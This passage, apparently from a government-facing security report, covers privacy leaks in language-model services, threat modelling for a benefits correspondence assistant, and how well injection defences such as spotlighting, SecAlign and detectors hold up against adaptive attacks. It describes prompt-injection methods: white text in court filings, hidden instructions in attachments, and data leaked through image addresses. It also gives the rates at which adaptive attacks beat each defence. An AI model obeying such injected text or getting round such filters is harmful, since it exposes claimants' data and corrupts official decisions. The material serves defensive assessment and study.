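The department's own logs need the same attention. GOV.UK Chat, for example, stores questions and answers for 12 months, which helps the team investigate errors but also keeps whatever the public typed. NCSC-IE warns that logs and outputs left behind after a system closes can still leak.

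Redaction software can also limit what a provider holds, by removing or replacing identifying details before text goes to the model or into a log. Simple versions search for fixed patterns such as phone numbers, as GOV.UK Chat's check on incoming questions does. Names and street addresses have no fixed pattern, so other tools use a trained model to recognise them. These tools miss some names and addresses and remove some harmless words.

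Removing every name may not make a person anonymous. A letter that mentions a rare illness, a small village and a recent house fire could identify its writer to any neighbour. Redaction can also remove what the task requires, since a model can't draft a letter about a change of address without the address. Some systems replace such details with placeholders and restore them in the reply. The provider never sees them, but the department has to protect the list that links placeholders to people.

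### Faults that show one user's data to another

A model's weights do not change while people use it, so the model does not by itself carry one person's conversation into another's. The surrounding software has to keep users apart by matching each request to an account, fetching that account's history and files, and returning the answer to the right user. A mistake in any of these steps can expose one person's data to another.

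Asana, which makes project-management software, found such a mistake on 4 June 2025. Without any outside attack, a bug in its MCP server, the connector for language models, could expose one organisation's data, including tasks, comments and uploaded files, to users in another. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* puts the duration at a month, and Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) gives Asana's estimate of about 1,000 affected customers. Asana took the server offline to investigate, according to UpGuard (2025), a company that assesses suppliers' security. Each connected user's permissions limited what the bug could expose, so giving a connector narrow permissions also reduces the harm when a supplier makes a mistake.

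An attacker can exploit weak separation between parts of a chat service without injecting a prompt. ChatGPT can display small interactive web pages inside a conversation, in a frame that is supposed to keep their code away from the rest of the site. Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, describes how the security firm Parameter Labs bypassed this restriction through an on-screen mathematics keyboard that accepted messages without checking where they came from. If a signed-in user opened an attacker's shared link, the attacker could take private data and act in that user's name. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid a $5,000 reward. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports another flaw, also fixed, that allowed access between accounts but required an injected instruction.

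When a department builds its own service, the application should check the user's identity every time it fetches data, including from a cache of earlier answers. Testers can give two accounts different made-up records, try to obtain one account's record while logged in to the other, and repeat the test after each release. When a department buys a product, it depends on the supplier's testing, but it can still limit which projects it connects, keep its own access logs and require the supplier to report such faults quickly.

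### What encrypted traffic reveals

Encryption hides the words of a conversation from anyone watching the network, but not how much data passes or when. Most chatbots send each piece of an answer as soon as the model produces it. The standard encryption for websites, TLS, adds a roughly constant amount to each piece:

encrypted size = original size + constant

An observer, such as an internet provider, a government or someone on the same café Wi-Fi, can see a sequence of packet sizes and delays that depends on the model's answer. This indirect route for leaking information is called a side channel. In 2024, Weiss and colleagues used packet sizes to work out the length of each token, then reconstructed plausible sentences from those lengths. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) aimed only to recognise the subject of a conversation.

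The two Microsoft researchers chose the legality of money laundering as their topic. They wrote 100 versions of the question with a language model's help and put each to 28 commercial models 100 times, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They recorded only the sizes and timings of the encrypted replies. They then trained classifiers on 80 of the versions and tested them on the other 20, so the classifiers had to recognise the topic in new wordings.

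The researchers estimated how well this would work for someone watching a large network where only about one conversation in 10,000 concerns the subject. For 17 of the 28 models, they estimated that an observer could find between 5 and 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. For eight of those models, the observer could find half. Conversations with Google's and Amazon's models were generally harder to identify.

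The estimate of no false alarms is fragile. If *r* is the share of target conversations the observer finds, and *f* the share of other conversations the observer wrongly flags, then

share of flagged conversations that are correct = r ÷ (r + 10,000 × f)

With *r* at 20%, wrongly flagging one conversation in 10,000 would reduce this share from 100% to about 17%. A collection of 11,716 unrelated questions is too small to rule out an error rate that low. McDonald and Bar Or advise interpreting the projection conservatively. However, the classifiers improved with more training data, and an observer who watches the same person over many conversations has more evidence.

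The researchers tested three defences. Each made the attack less accurate without stopping it:

| Defence | How it works | Effect on the classifier's score for GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Adds a random amount of filler to each piece | 97.5% to 92.9% |
| Batching | Sends five tokens at a time | 98.2% to 94.8% |
| Injected packets | Sends fake pieces among the real ones | 98.1% to 93.3% |

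The score combines how many target conversations the classifier finds with how often its alarms are right. The defences worked unusually poorly on GPT-4o mini, and batching worked much better on most other models. Fake packets double or triple the traffic. OpenAI and Microsoft chose padding, which McDonald and Bar Or think is probably enough to stop the attack being a practical risk for now. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to do so, and several never answered.

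A department can ask its provider which defence it uses. It can also have its own server hold each answer until it is complete and send it in one piece, so an observer sees only the total size and time. Users wait longer for the first words, but a service that checks each answer before showing it has to wait anyway. None of these defences hides which website someone visits, so the address of a chatbot that deals only with asylum claims still reveals the subject.

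### Staff and public chatbots

Sometimes an employee sends the data out. In March 2025 a temporary worker at the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority in Australia uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT, which the authority had not approved. The spreadsheet had more than 12,000 rows and came from a programme for homeowners in a flood-prone region. It contained information about 2,031 people, including names, addresses, dates of birth and some health details, according to the authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*. It did not contain passport, driving licence or tax file numbers, and the authority has found no sign that anyone else obtained the data.

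The authority announced the breach in October 2025, almost seven months after the upload (GovTech Review, *NSW Reconstruction Authority reveals serious data breach*, 2025). An independent review found weaknesses in the authority's governance, training and data security. The authority has since blocked uploads of personal information to AI tools, expanded its training and limited manual downloads from systems such as the one it uses to manage grants. The limit on downloads may prove the most useful, because an employee who can't export thousands of rows can't paste them into any website, including one the authority hasn't blocked.

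The second case concerns the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends federal networks. In January 2026 Politico reported that its acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in summer 2025. The documents were unclassified but marked "for official use only". TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026) gives the officials' account. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, blocked ChatGPT for most employees, but Gottumukkala had asked for an exception. Security sensors raised several alerts in the first week of August 2025, and the department began a review, whose conclusions are not public.

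CISA confirmed that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place", but said he last used it in mid-July, which conflicts with the date of the alerts. The account of the uploads comes from unnamed officials. In a letter to Gottumukkala, Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked whether the report was accurate and whether anyone had asked OpenAI to remove the documents. Later that month, DHS moved Gottumukkala to another post amid wider doubts about his suitability, according to Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026).

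A ban alone leaves staff with the same work but no approved tool to do it. In half the organisations that answered NCSC-IE's survey, only some employees had access to a cloud-based language model. NCSC-IE warns that a gap between approved and unapproved use increases the risk. The Department of Homeland Security had an internal chatbot, DHSChat, that kept what users typed inside federal networks. The CISA case suggests that an approved alternative also needs firm rules about exceptions, including those for the most senior staff.

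### What data-loss prevention can catch

The sensors in the CISA case are data-loss prevention (DLP) tools. These tools inspect files and text in transit for patterns such as tax numbers or labels such as "confidential", and block the transfer or raise an alert when they find a match. If a tool only raises an alert, the data has already gone by the time anyone reads it. Strict blocking also stops legitimate work, which creates pressure for exceptions. DLP tools miss sensitive text that has no label or recognisable pattern, and they cannot monitor what an employee types into a personal phone.

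Organisations also use DLP to stop an approved assistant from reading certain files, but this depends on the assistant's software enforcing the rule. On 21 January 2026, customers noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat was summarising emails whose confidentiality labels should have stopped it from reading them. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) cites Microsoft's notice of 3 February, which attributed the fault to a "code issue" affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Microsoft confirmed the fault.

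The emails were in users' own folders, so the fault did not by itself show them to strangers. But it sent the model text that the organisation had decided to withhold, and administrators could not tell this from the settings. A department can test such a rule by putting a labelled dummy email in every folder and asking the assistant about each one. Repeating the test regularly helps because Microsoft can change Copilot without the customer installing anything.

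## What should a threat model for a government service contain?

A threat model is a written account of what a service must protect, from whom, through which entry points, and what the consequences of an attack would be. It helps a team work out which attacks matter for its own service. NCSC-IE lists a missing threat model first among the design-stage risks of an AI project. Almost 60% of respondents to its survey planned to pilot new AI tools within a year, which suggests that many Irish public bodies will soon need a threat model. But only 12 of the 77 people NCSC-IE approached replied.

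The team lists the assets, likely attackers and entry points, marks the trust boundaries, and writes down the worst case for each tool. It then rates the likelihood and impact of each risk. Suppose a benefits department is planning a correspondence assistant. The public sends letters and emails, and software turns the paper letters into text. A language model reads each message, searches the department's case files and published guidance, and saves a draft reply to the case record. A caseworker reads the draft in a browser, edits it and sends it. The search covers only case files the caseworker may open, but every caseworker may open any of 60,000 ordinary claims. The software logs each request, but nobody reviews the logs.

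### Assets and attackers

The most obvious asset is the case files, which hold addresses, bank details, medical evidence and the names of children. NCSC-IE also lists login systems, servers and models, agents, suppliers and working processes. Teams can easily forget the working processes. The department's decisions have to be correct, and people have to be able to trust its letters.

The department holds information that people had little choice about giving. A company's customers can often refuse to share sensitive data or go elsewhere, but a claimant who withholds an address or a medical report may lose the money they live on. Some of this information could put people in danger if it leaked, such as the address of someone hiding from a violent partner.

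The department's answers also affect what people receive. *CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) cites a test in which 11 language models faced 22,066 questions of the kind people ask the UK government. The models tried to answer nearly all of them, and their mistakes included wrong advice on benefit eligibility and tax deadlines. An attacker could deliberately cause the same kind of error. The UK Government requires a human to make any decision that affects someone's legal rights, but an injected instruction can still distort the summary that the human reads.

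| Attacker | Likely aim | Starting position |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant, or someone writing about a claimant | A favourable decision, or trouble for a neighbour or former partner | A plausible reason to write |
| Fraudster | Bank details and identities | Can write many times under different names |
| Foreign state | The address of a dissident or an official | Skilled staff, money and time |
| Insider | Information about someone they know | A login and permission to open files |

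The UK Government warns that an attacker could use a language model to write thousands of requests that seem to come from different people. It is most concerned about procurement, recruitment, freedom of information requests and claims that depend on evidence. A fraudster could use the same method to try thousands of wordings of a prompt injection.

### Entry points and trust boundaries

Anyone can write to the department, and it has to read what they send. The text of a letter is only one of the entry points. In a technical note for Brazil's courts, the National Council of Justice, CNJ (2026), lists places where someone could put an instruction in a legal filing, including attachments, hidden text, comments, invisible layers and metadata (details stored with a file, such as its author). A claimant's PDF can contain all of these too.

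The case files are another entry point because they contain earlier letters. An instruction in one of these letters might have no effect when the letter arrives but take effect a year later, when a search returns the letter as background for a new reply.

A trust boundary is a point where text or data passes between parties with different rights. At each boundary, the team records who could have influenced the text or data and what the software checks. When a letter enters the prompt, it comes from a stranger, and nothing in this design checks it for instructions. When the model requests a case file, the search checks the caseworker's permissions, but the letter may have caused the request, and its writer has no right to see anyone else's file. When the draft appears on screen, the browser may load an image from an address in the draft. Each prompt also goes to the company that runs the model,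 which may keep a copy.

The reply crosses the boundary that most needs attention. In EchoLeak, the researchers had to find a relay through Teams to get data out, but here the department sends the assistant's text to the person who wrote the letter as part of its normal work. The only check is the caseworker, who may have 50 drafts to read that day and may not notice that an address belongs to someone else.

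### The worst case for each tool

For each tool, the team assumes that an attacker controls the model completely and asks how much harm the attacker could do with that tool. The team then doesn't have to guess how well the model resists injection.

| Function | Normal use | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Searching case files | Finds the letter-writer's claim | Collects details from any of the 60,000 claims |
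| Searching guidance | Finds the rules that apply | Little harm, because the guidance is public |
| Saving a draft | Stores a reply for the caseworker | Stores a false statement, or an instruction that the assistant reads the next time it opens the case |
| Displaying a draft | Shows formatted text | Sends case data to an outside server through an image address |

Researchers have shown how an instruction can spread once an assistant stores it. Their Morris II worm entered an email assistant's document store through one message. The assistant then wrote emails containing both the instruction and sensitive information, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*.

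The worst case becomes much more serious once a tool can move money. In one invented scenario in NCSC-IE's assessment, a tax authority uses agents to sort cases and take follow-up actions. A criminal exploits a flaw in the software that coordinates the agents and makes them bypass fraud checks, issue refunds and send out taxpayers' data. The correspondence assistant can't make payments, so its threat model has no equivalent risk unless someone adds a payment tool.

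NCSC-IE's table of assets and threats is a useful starting list, but a team shouldn't copy it unchanged. The table lists prompt injection as a main threat to login systems and agents but omits it from the row for data, even though NCSC-IE's account of EchoLeak describes an injection that stole data.

### How OWASP turns judgements into ratings

The department now has more risks than it can deal with at once, so it needs a way to rank them. A common method comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, or OWASP. It starts from the formula

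risk = likelihood × impact

but combines the two with a grid instead of multiplying them.

An assessor estimates likelihood by scoring eight factors from 0 to 9 and taking the average. Four factors describe the attackers: their skill, motive, opportunity (the access and resources they need) and group size. The other four describe the weakness: how easy it is to discover, how easy it is to exploit, how well known it is, and how likely the organisation is to detect an attack. OWASP gives set options, each with a score, for every factor. For example, an attack that requires full access or expensive resources scores 0 for opportunity, and one that requires no access or resources scores 9.

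Impact has four technical factors, which are the loss of confidentiality, integrity, availability and accountability. It also has four business factors: financial damage, reputation, legal compliance and privacy. The assessor averages each group separately, and OWASP advises using the business average if the organisation knows enough to estimate it. An average below 3 is LOW, from 3 to just under 6 is MEDIUM, and 6 or more is HIGH. The grid then gives the overall severity:

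| | Likelihood LOW | Likelihood MEDIUM | Likelihood HIGH |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Impact HIGH** | Medium | High | Critical |
| **Impact MEDIUM** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Impact LOW** | Note | Low | Medium |

In OWASP's example, the likelihood averages 4.375 and the technical impact 7.25, which together give a severity of High. But the business impact averages 2.25, so the final severity is Low.

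OWASP scores attackers' skill from 1 for none to 9 for professional hacking skills, presumably because experts succeed more often, though it acknowledges a long debate about how to score skill. This scale can be misleading for prompt injection. If an attack is so simple that any claimant could try it, claimants score 1 for skill, which lowers the likelihood rating even though the simplicity makes an attempt more likely.

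### The UK playbook's two ratings

The UK Government followed OWASP's approach in its February 2025 playbook and added two impact factors, misinformation and harm to users. Two of the playbook's five scenarios involve prompt injection.

One scenario concerns a chatbot on a public website. Its system prompt restricts it to questions about one service, and a malicious user writes a prompt that gets round the restriction. The UK Government rates the likelihood HIGH. It rates the impact LOW if only one user sees the answer and it has little effect, but HIGH if someone comes to harm, such as by following a link to a fraudulent payment site. On OWASP's grid, the overall risk is Medium in the first case and Critical in the second. The suggested defences are extra wording in the prompt, filters and a more robust model. The playbook warns that none of them guarantees protection.

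The other scenario concerns a search tool that summarises a civil servant's emails. An attacker sends an attachment with hidden instructions, and the tool passes the attachment to the model along with private messages. The model puts the private data into a link, and software that previews links then sends the data out automatically. The UK Government rates the likelihood LOW and the impact HIGH, which gives a rating of Medium on the grid.

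Four months later, EchoLeak demonstrated a very similar attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, and SearchLeak and ReLeak followed in 2026. These attacks also exposed gaps in the playbook's four suggested defences for this scenario:

| Suggested defence | What the Copilot attacks revealed |
|---|---|
| Filter likely injections out of retrieved text | EchoLeak and ReLeak got past Microsoft's filters |
| Allow only links to known sites | EchoLeak and SearchLeak sent data through trusted Microsoft services |
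| Block network requests to dangerous addresses | Some requests came from Microsoft's servers, outside the customer's network |
| Leave unread emails out of the search | This would delay a zero-click attack only until the employee opened the email |

The LOW rating was hard to justify even in February 2025. Anyone can send an email, so opportunity and group size both score 9. Even if the other six factors all get OWASP's lowest score, 1, the total is 24 and the average is 3.0, which is already MEDIUM. The playbook also noted that similar techniques had already worked against commercial products. The UK Government did not publish its factor scores and may have rated the scenario by judgement, which OWASP allows.

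With more realistic scores, the rating rises further. Suppose the attacker is an advanced computer user (5) with a possible reward (4). The flaw is difficult to discover (3) and exploit (3), injection is public knowledge (9), and the organisation keeps logs without reviewing them (8). The average is then 6.25, which is HIGH, and the severity becomes Critical. This may overstate the danger, since specialists found the Copilot flaws, Microsoft fixed them, and no victims are known. But MEDIUM is the lowest rating the arithmetic supports, and it still raises the severity from Medium to High.

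### What attackers have tried outside laboratories

OWASP's likelihood score measures how exposed a target is and how easy it is to attack. It doesn't count attacks, so a team also needs to know what attackers have done. Published accounts often mix attempts by real attackers with demonstrations by researchers, and neither is the same as confirmed harm.

The Center for Internet Security's *Prompt Injections* (March 2026) calls injection "likely an increasing threat" to US state and local governments because they use generative AI widely, the technology is susceptible, and attackers intend to target it. In a 2025 survey of 51 state and territorial chief information officers, 82% said that employees used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53% a year earlier, according to Help Net Security. Among other measures, *Prompt Injections* recommends an inventory of everything AI tools can reach,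 and human approval before a tool runs code or deletes data.

Some of the paper's main cases are demonstrations, although its press release, the Center for Internet Security's *New CIS Report Warns Prompt Injection Attacks Pose Growing Risk* (2026), refers to real-world examples of attackers stealing data. The demonstrations include Morris II and GeminiJack, in which the security company Noma Security hid instructions in shared Google documents and calendar entries to extract company data. A stronger example of a real attack is the July 2025 update to Amazon Q, a coding assistant, which contained a prompt telling the assistant to delete files and cloud data. Amazon issued a patch two days later, and Help Net Security mentions no resulting damage.

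Google's threat intelligence teams searched Common Crawl, an archive of the open web that captures 2 to 3 billion pages a month, for phrases typical of prompt injections. A language model then classified each match by intent, and people checked the results. Most of the injections were pranks, helpful notes for AI summaries, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI tools away. A small number were crude attempts to steal data or delete files. This malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though Google gave no absolute numbers. The archive leaves out most social media and contains no private email, so it is a poor guide to the injections that reach a department's inbox.

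Other reports point to fraud. The security company Forcepoint found a web page containing a complete PayPal transaction for an AI agent to carry out, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* also describes injections found on live websites, and Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools for such attacks. In October 2026, the security company Barracuda reported phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants as well as a message for the human reader, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*. This finding is the most relevant to the playbook's email scenario. All the reported cases are attempts, with no confirmed losses.

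The clearest evidence about public bodies comes from courts, which also have to read what strangers send them. In July 2026, a man representing himself in a Connecticut court filed documents with instructions hidden in tiny white type, telling any AI system to agree with him. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reports that someone at the court noticed odd white space on the page. The court does not use AI to process documents, so the attempt could not have worked, but the judge still took away the man's right to file electronically. SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) describes this as probably the first such sanction in the US.

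Brazilian courts have dealt with several cases:

- In a claim before a labour court in Parauapebas, hidden text told any AI tool to prepare a superficial defence, which suggests that the target was the other side's software. The judge imposed a penalty of 10% of the claim's value, according to Elias, Matias Advogados' *Institutional AI and Sanctions* (2026). The court's own AI tool had detected the text, according to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*.
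- A regional labour appeal court, the Tribunal Regional do Trabalho da 5ª Região, found white text at the end of an appeal asking for every request to succeed. It imposed a fine and ordered disciplinary and criminal inquiries.
- In September 2026 two Supreme Court justices voted to fine a lawyer in that court's first case of this kind. The lawyer admitted the tactic, and one of the justices denied using AI for votes, according to Macia (2026), in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*. Pontes (2026), in *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema*, reports a fine of 5,000 reais for commands hidden in a petition.

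Even before the Supreme Court cases, CNJ had concluded that injection was no longer a hypothetical risk for the courts. Ordinary litigants and lawyers made these attempts, using nothing more advanced than white text. A benefits department should expect some claimants to do the same. Other attempts may have gone unnoticed.

*Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas*, by the security company Intrinsec, separates research from real incidents more carefully than most reports. Of its 36 public cases involving language models in organisations, 20 were real incidents and 16 were research. Two of the incidents and three of the research cases involved indirect injection. In one of those incidents, Microsoft discovered more than 50 prompts from 31 companies, placed behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and links, that instructed the user's assistant to favour the company in future answers. Intrinsec selected the most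 notable cases, so the totals do not measure how often each kind of attack happens.

Intrinsec also notes that much of the damage comes from ordinary break-ins, such as stolen passwords, combined with AI tools that have too much access. The insider row in the department's threat model should therefore also cover an outsider who has stolen a caseworker's login.

No one confirmed in any of these cases that an injected instruction had made a government language-model component disclose data or change a decision. This is a reason to treat the likelihood scores with caution. But few public bodies monitor their AI tools closely, so a successful attack could go unnoticed.

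### Scoring the correspondence assistant

The department picks four risks from its list and scores each one against the attacker most likely to cause it:

- **Reply:** a fraudster's letter makes the assistant include another claimant's details in a draft, and the caseworker sends it.
- **Image:** a foreign state's letter makes the assistant put case data into an image address, and the caseworker's browser loads it.
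- **False summary:** a claimant's letter makes the assistant misreport the evidence, and the caseworker relies on it.
- **Insider:** a caseworker uses the assistant to look up someone they know.

| Likelihood factor | Reply | Image | False summary | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 5 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Motive | 9 | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| Opportunity | 9 | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| Size of group | 9 | 9 | 9 | 4 |
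| Ease of discovery | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Ease of exploit | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Awareness | 9 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Detection | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| **Average** | **6.9 HIGH** | **7.4 HIGH** | **7.1 HIGH** | **4.9 MEDIUM** |

The false summary is easier to discover and exploit than the first two risks because the letter only has to influence the text about the writer's own case. Claimants can also find out that the assistant exists, since the UK Government requires central departments to publish a record of the algorithmic tools they use in making decisions. The foreign state's group size is 9 because OWASP scores group size by who can reach the system, and any outsider can write a letter.

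The department uses OWASP's business factors to rate impact but has to adapt them. OWASP measures financial damage by its effect on annual profit, which the department replaces with its annual budget. The department also adds harm to a person, as the UK Government did, and sets its own scale for it: 1 for inconvenience, 5 for lost or delayed money, and 9 for physical danger.

| Impact factor | Reply | Image | False summary | Insider |
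|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial damage | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Reputation | 5 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Non-compliance | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Privacy | 3 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Harm to a person | 9 | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| **Average** | **4.6 MEDIUM** | **6.6 HIGH** | **3.6 MEDIUM** | **4.6 MEDIUM** |

Averaging the scores can understate a severe harm. If a violent man learns where his former partner lives, he may kill her, yet the impact of the reply risk is rated MEDIUM because the other four scores are lower. The department therefore adds a rule that a score of 9 for harm to a person makes the impact HIGH, whatever the average. OWASP encourages organisations to adapt the method in this way. With the rule, the reply and image risks are Critical, and the false summary and insider risks are High.

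All these scores are judgements, and another assessor would choose some of them differently. But changing one factor by one point changes a likelihood average by only 0.125, so small disagreements rarely change a rating. The reply risk would have to lose eight points to drop to MEDIUM.

For the same reason, the department can do little to lower the likelihood. If staff start reviewing the logs, the detection score for the reply risk falls from 8 to 3 and the average from 6.9 to 6.25. If the department also finds a model so resistant that an attack is only theoretical, the average falls to 6.0, which is still HIGH. Opportunity, group size and awareness together contribute 27 points, and the department can't change those scores while it accepts letters from everyone.

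The department can do much more to reduce the impact. If the search could open only the letter-writer's own case, the assistant could no longer put another claimant's file into the reply. Every impact score for that risk would then fall to 2 or less, and the severity would drop from Critical to Medium, even with the likelihood still HIGH. This works only if the department checks who wrote the letter, because otherwise a fraudster could write in another claimant's name.

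## How far do training and filters make a model resist injection?

The worst cases in the benefits department's threat model assume that an attacker controls the language model completely. The department can try to make this rarer by choosing a model whose developer trained it to ignore injected instructions, marking text from outsiders, or filtering incoming letters. Suppliers tend to sum up the effect of such measures in one percentage, but the same filter can let through 0% of attacks in one test and 71% in another.

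### What an attack success rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of attempted injections that achieve the attacker's goal in a test. Most tests of agents use a simulated office, bank or shop. A user gives the agent an ordinary task, and the testers hide an injection in something the agent reads while doing it. Software then checks whether the agent followed the injected instructions, such as by sending a file to an outside address.

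An agent that refused every job would have an attack success rate of 0%, so testers also measure usefulness. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure the share of jobs the agent completes without an attack and the share it completes under attack. Refusal is often the right response to a jailbreak, but in an indirect injection the user is innocent and still needs the work done.

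Researchers also calculate attack success rates in different ways. Some divide successes by attempts. Others give the attacker many attempts at each scenario and count the scenario as lost if any attempt works, as *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) did in one experiment. The second method gives a higher rate for the same model.

The choice of attacks matters even more. A fixed test runs the same list of known injections against every defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs an injection for the defence being tested and keeps revising it. A developer can do well on a fixed list by training on similar examples, so a good score is weak evidence that the defence will stop an attacker who writes something new.

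Even an accurate success rate can mislead, because attackers can try again. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, then the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a supplier's model resists 99% of injections, the chance that 100 tries all fail is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. A fraudster who sends 100 letters therefore has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and the chance passes 50% at the 69th letter.

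The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another, but some targets are much harder than others. In an extreme case, an average success rate of 1% could mean that an attack always works in one scenario out of 100 and never works in the other 99, so repeating it would make no difference. Real results lie in between. VentureBeat reports that when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the formula, the success rate should have reached 79% by the eighth attempt, but it took 200 attempts to reach 78.6%.

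Learning from earlier tries helps an attacker. Wallace and colleagues gave an attacking model the same number of tries either independently or in sequence, where it could see the result of each earlier try. It succeeded more often in sequence, and the advantage grew with the number of tries. Someone writing to a benefits department learns slowly because they see only the reply, and staff who notice an odd letter may block them. But a fraudster could practise on their own copy of the same model.

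### Marking text from outsiders

In 2024 Microsoft researchers proposed "spotlighting", which marks outside text to show the model where it came from. The simplest version puts markers before and after the text, like the bracketed labels in Defra's template, which a letter-writer can imitate. A stronger version puts a chosen symbol between all the words of the letter, so that every part is marked. Another converts the whole letter into a code that a capable model can still read. In each case, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text.

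A team can add these methods to any model with little effort. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested similar measures on five models, using 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents had proved especially vulnerable. With no defence, 58.2% of the attacks succeeded. Labels showing where each piece of text came from cut this to 25.7%, and explicit warnings against injected instructions cut it to 14.3%. The warnings lowered Gemma-3-12B's task completion rate by 16.9 percentage points but raised GPT-4o-mini's by 8.6 points.

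That test did not use attacks designed to get around the labels or warnings. Both defences also depend on the model following the operator's instruction over an injected one, which is the ability that injection attacks target.

### Training a model to rank instructions

Developers can train that ability directly, as OpenAI does with its instruction hierarchy, an order of priority for operators, users and tools. In one kind of training example, the operator's message might tell the model never to reveal a PIN, while a lower-ranked message is designed to extract it. Software checks whether the PIN appears in the reply and rewards the model if it doesn't. For indirect injection, the hostile text sits in an email, web page or file, and the model is rewarded for ignoring it and finishing the user's task. Over many examples, training adjusts the model's parameters to make the rewarded behaviour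 more likely.

SecAlign uses preference training, which compares two replies to the same prompt. The prompt contains an injection. One reply does the user's job and the other obeys the injection. A standard form of preference training adjusts the model to reduce

loss = −log σ(β × (G − B))

Here *G* is how much training has raised the log-probability of the good reply, and *B* is the same for the bad reply. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant the developer chooses. Before training, *G* and *B* are zero and the loss is about 0.69. The loss falls as the model increasingly favours the good reply over the bad one.

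What the model learns depends on the injections in its training examples. According to He and colleagues, SecAlign's developers built these injections from a fixed mixture of templates. The model learns to ignore text that resembles those templates, so an attacker may get past it by making the same request in another style.

### Separate detectors

A detector is a separate program that screens text entering or leaving the model. PIGuard, PromptGuard and Protect AI's detector are small language models trained on harmless text and known attacks. Google sells a detector called Model Armor. If a detector flags text, such as a letter, the application can block it or remove the suspicious part. A department can add a detector without changing its main model, which makes detectors easy to sell.

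Other detectors look at behaviour instead of wording. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless request for a summary. If the agent tries to take the same action in both runs, the outside text probably caused it, and MELON raises an alarm.

Detectors' false alarms can create extra work for staff and stop agents from completing ordinary jobs. If a department receives 10,000 letters a day, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of them leaves staff with 100 harmless letters to check. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that PIGuard and Protect AI's detector reduced the share of ordinary jobs that agents completed by a quarter to a half on every model tested, because the detectors removed harmless content that the agents needed.

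### What happens when the attacker adapts

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tested how well 12 published defences held up against determined attackers. Ten of the defences were against prompt injection and two were against jailbreaks. For each, the researchers picked the kind of automated attack they thought most likely to work and gave it plenty of computing power. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences by hand.

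| Defence against injection | Method | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by origin | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign, a successor to SecAlign | Preference training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detectors | Over 90% each |
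| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| MELON | Compares two runs | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

The remaining injection defence, Data Sentinel, failed in every trial, though the team scored it differently. The two jailbreak defences failed in at least 96% of cases. Several of these defences had looked strong in fixed tests, where attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

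These percentages don't predict how many hostile letters would succeed against a department. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a well-resourced attacker could break each defence, not how much effort it took. Their automated attacks on the detectors also received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which an outsider would not normally see. But on a selected set of scenarios, the human competitors, taken together, succeeded in all of them, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

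AutoDojo tests defences against a weaker and more realistic attacker. This attacker doesn't know which defence is in place, learns only whether each injection worked, and gets six rounds of revision. On GPT-4o-mini, its success rate against PIGuard was still 28.0%, up from 0.0% in the fixed test. The rate rose from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI's detector, and from 12.6% to 33.4% against a filter called DataFilter. With no defence, the same attacker succeeded 52.4% of the time, so PIGuard still stopped nearly half of the injections that would have worked.

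PIGuard's results also depend heavily on the model it protects and on the attacker:
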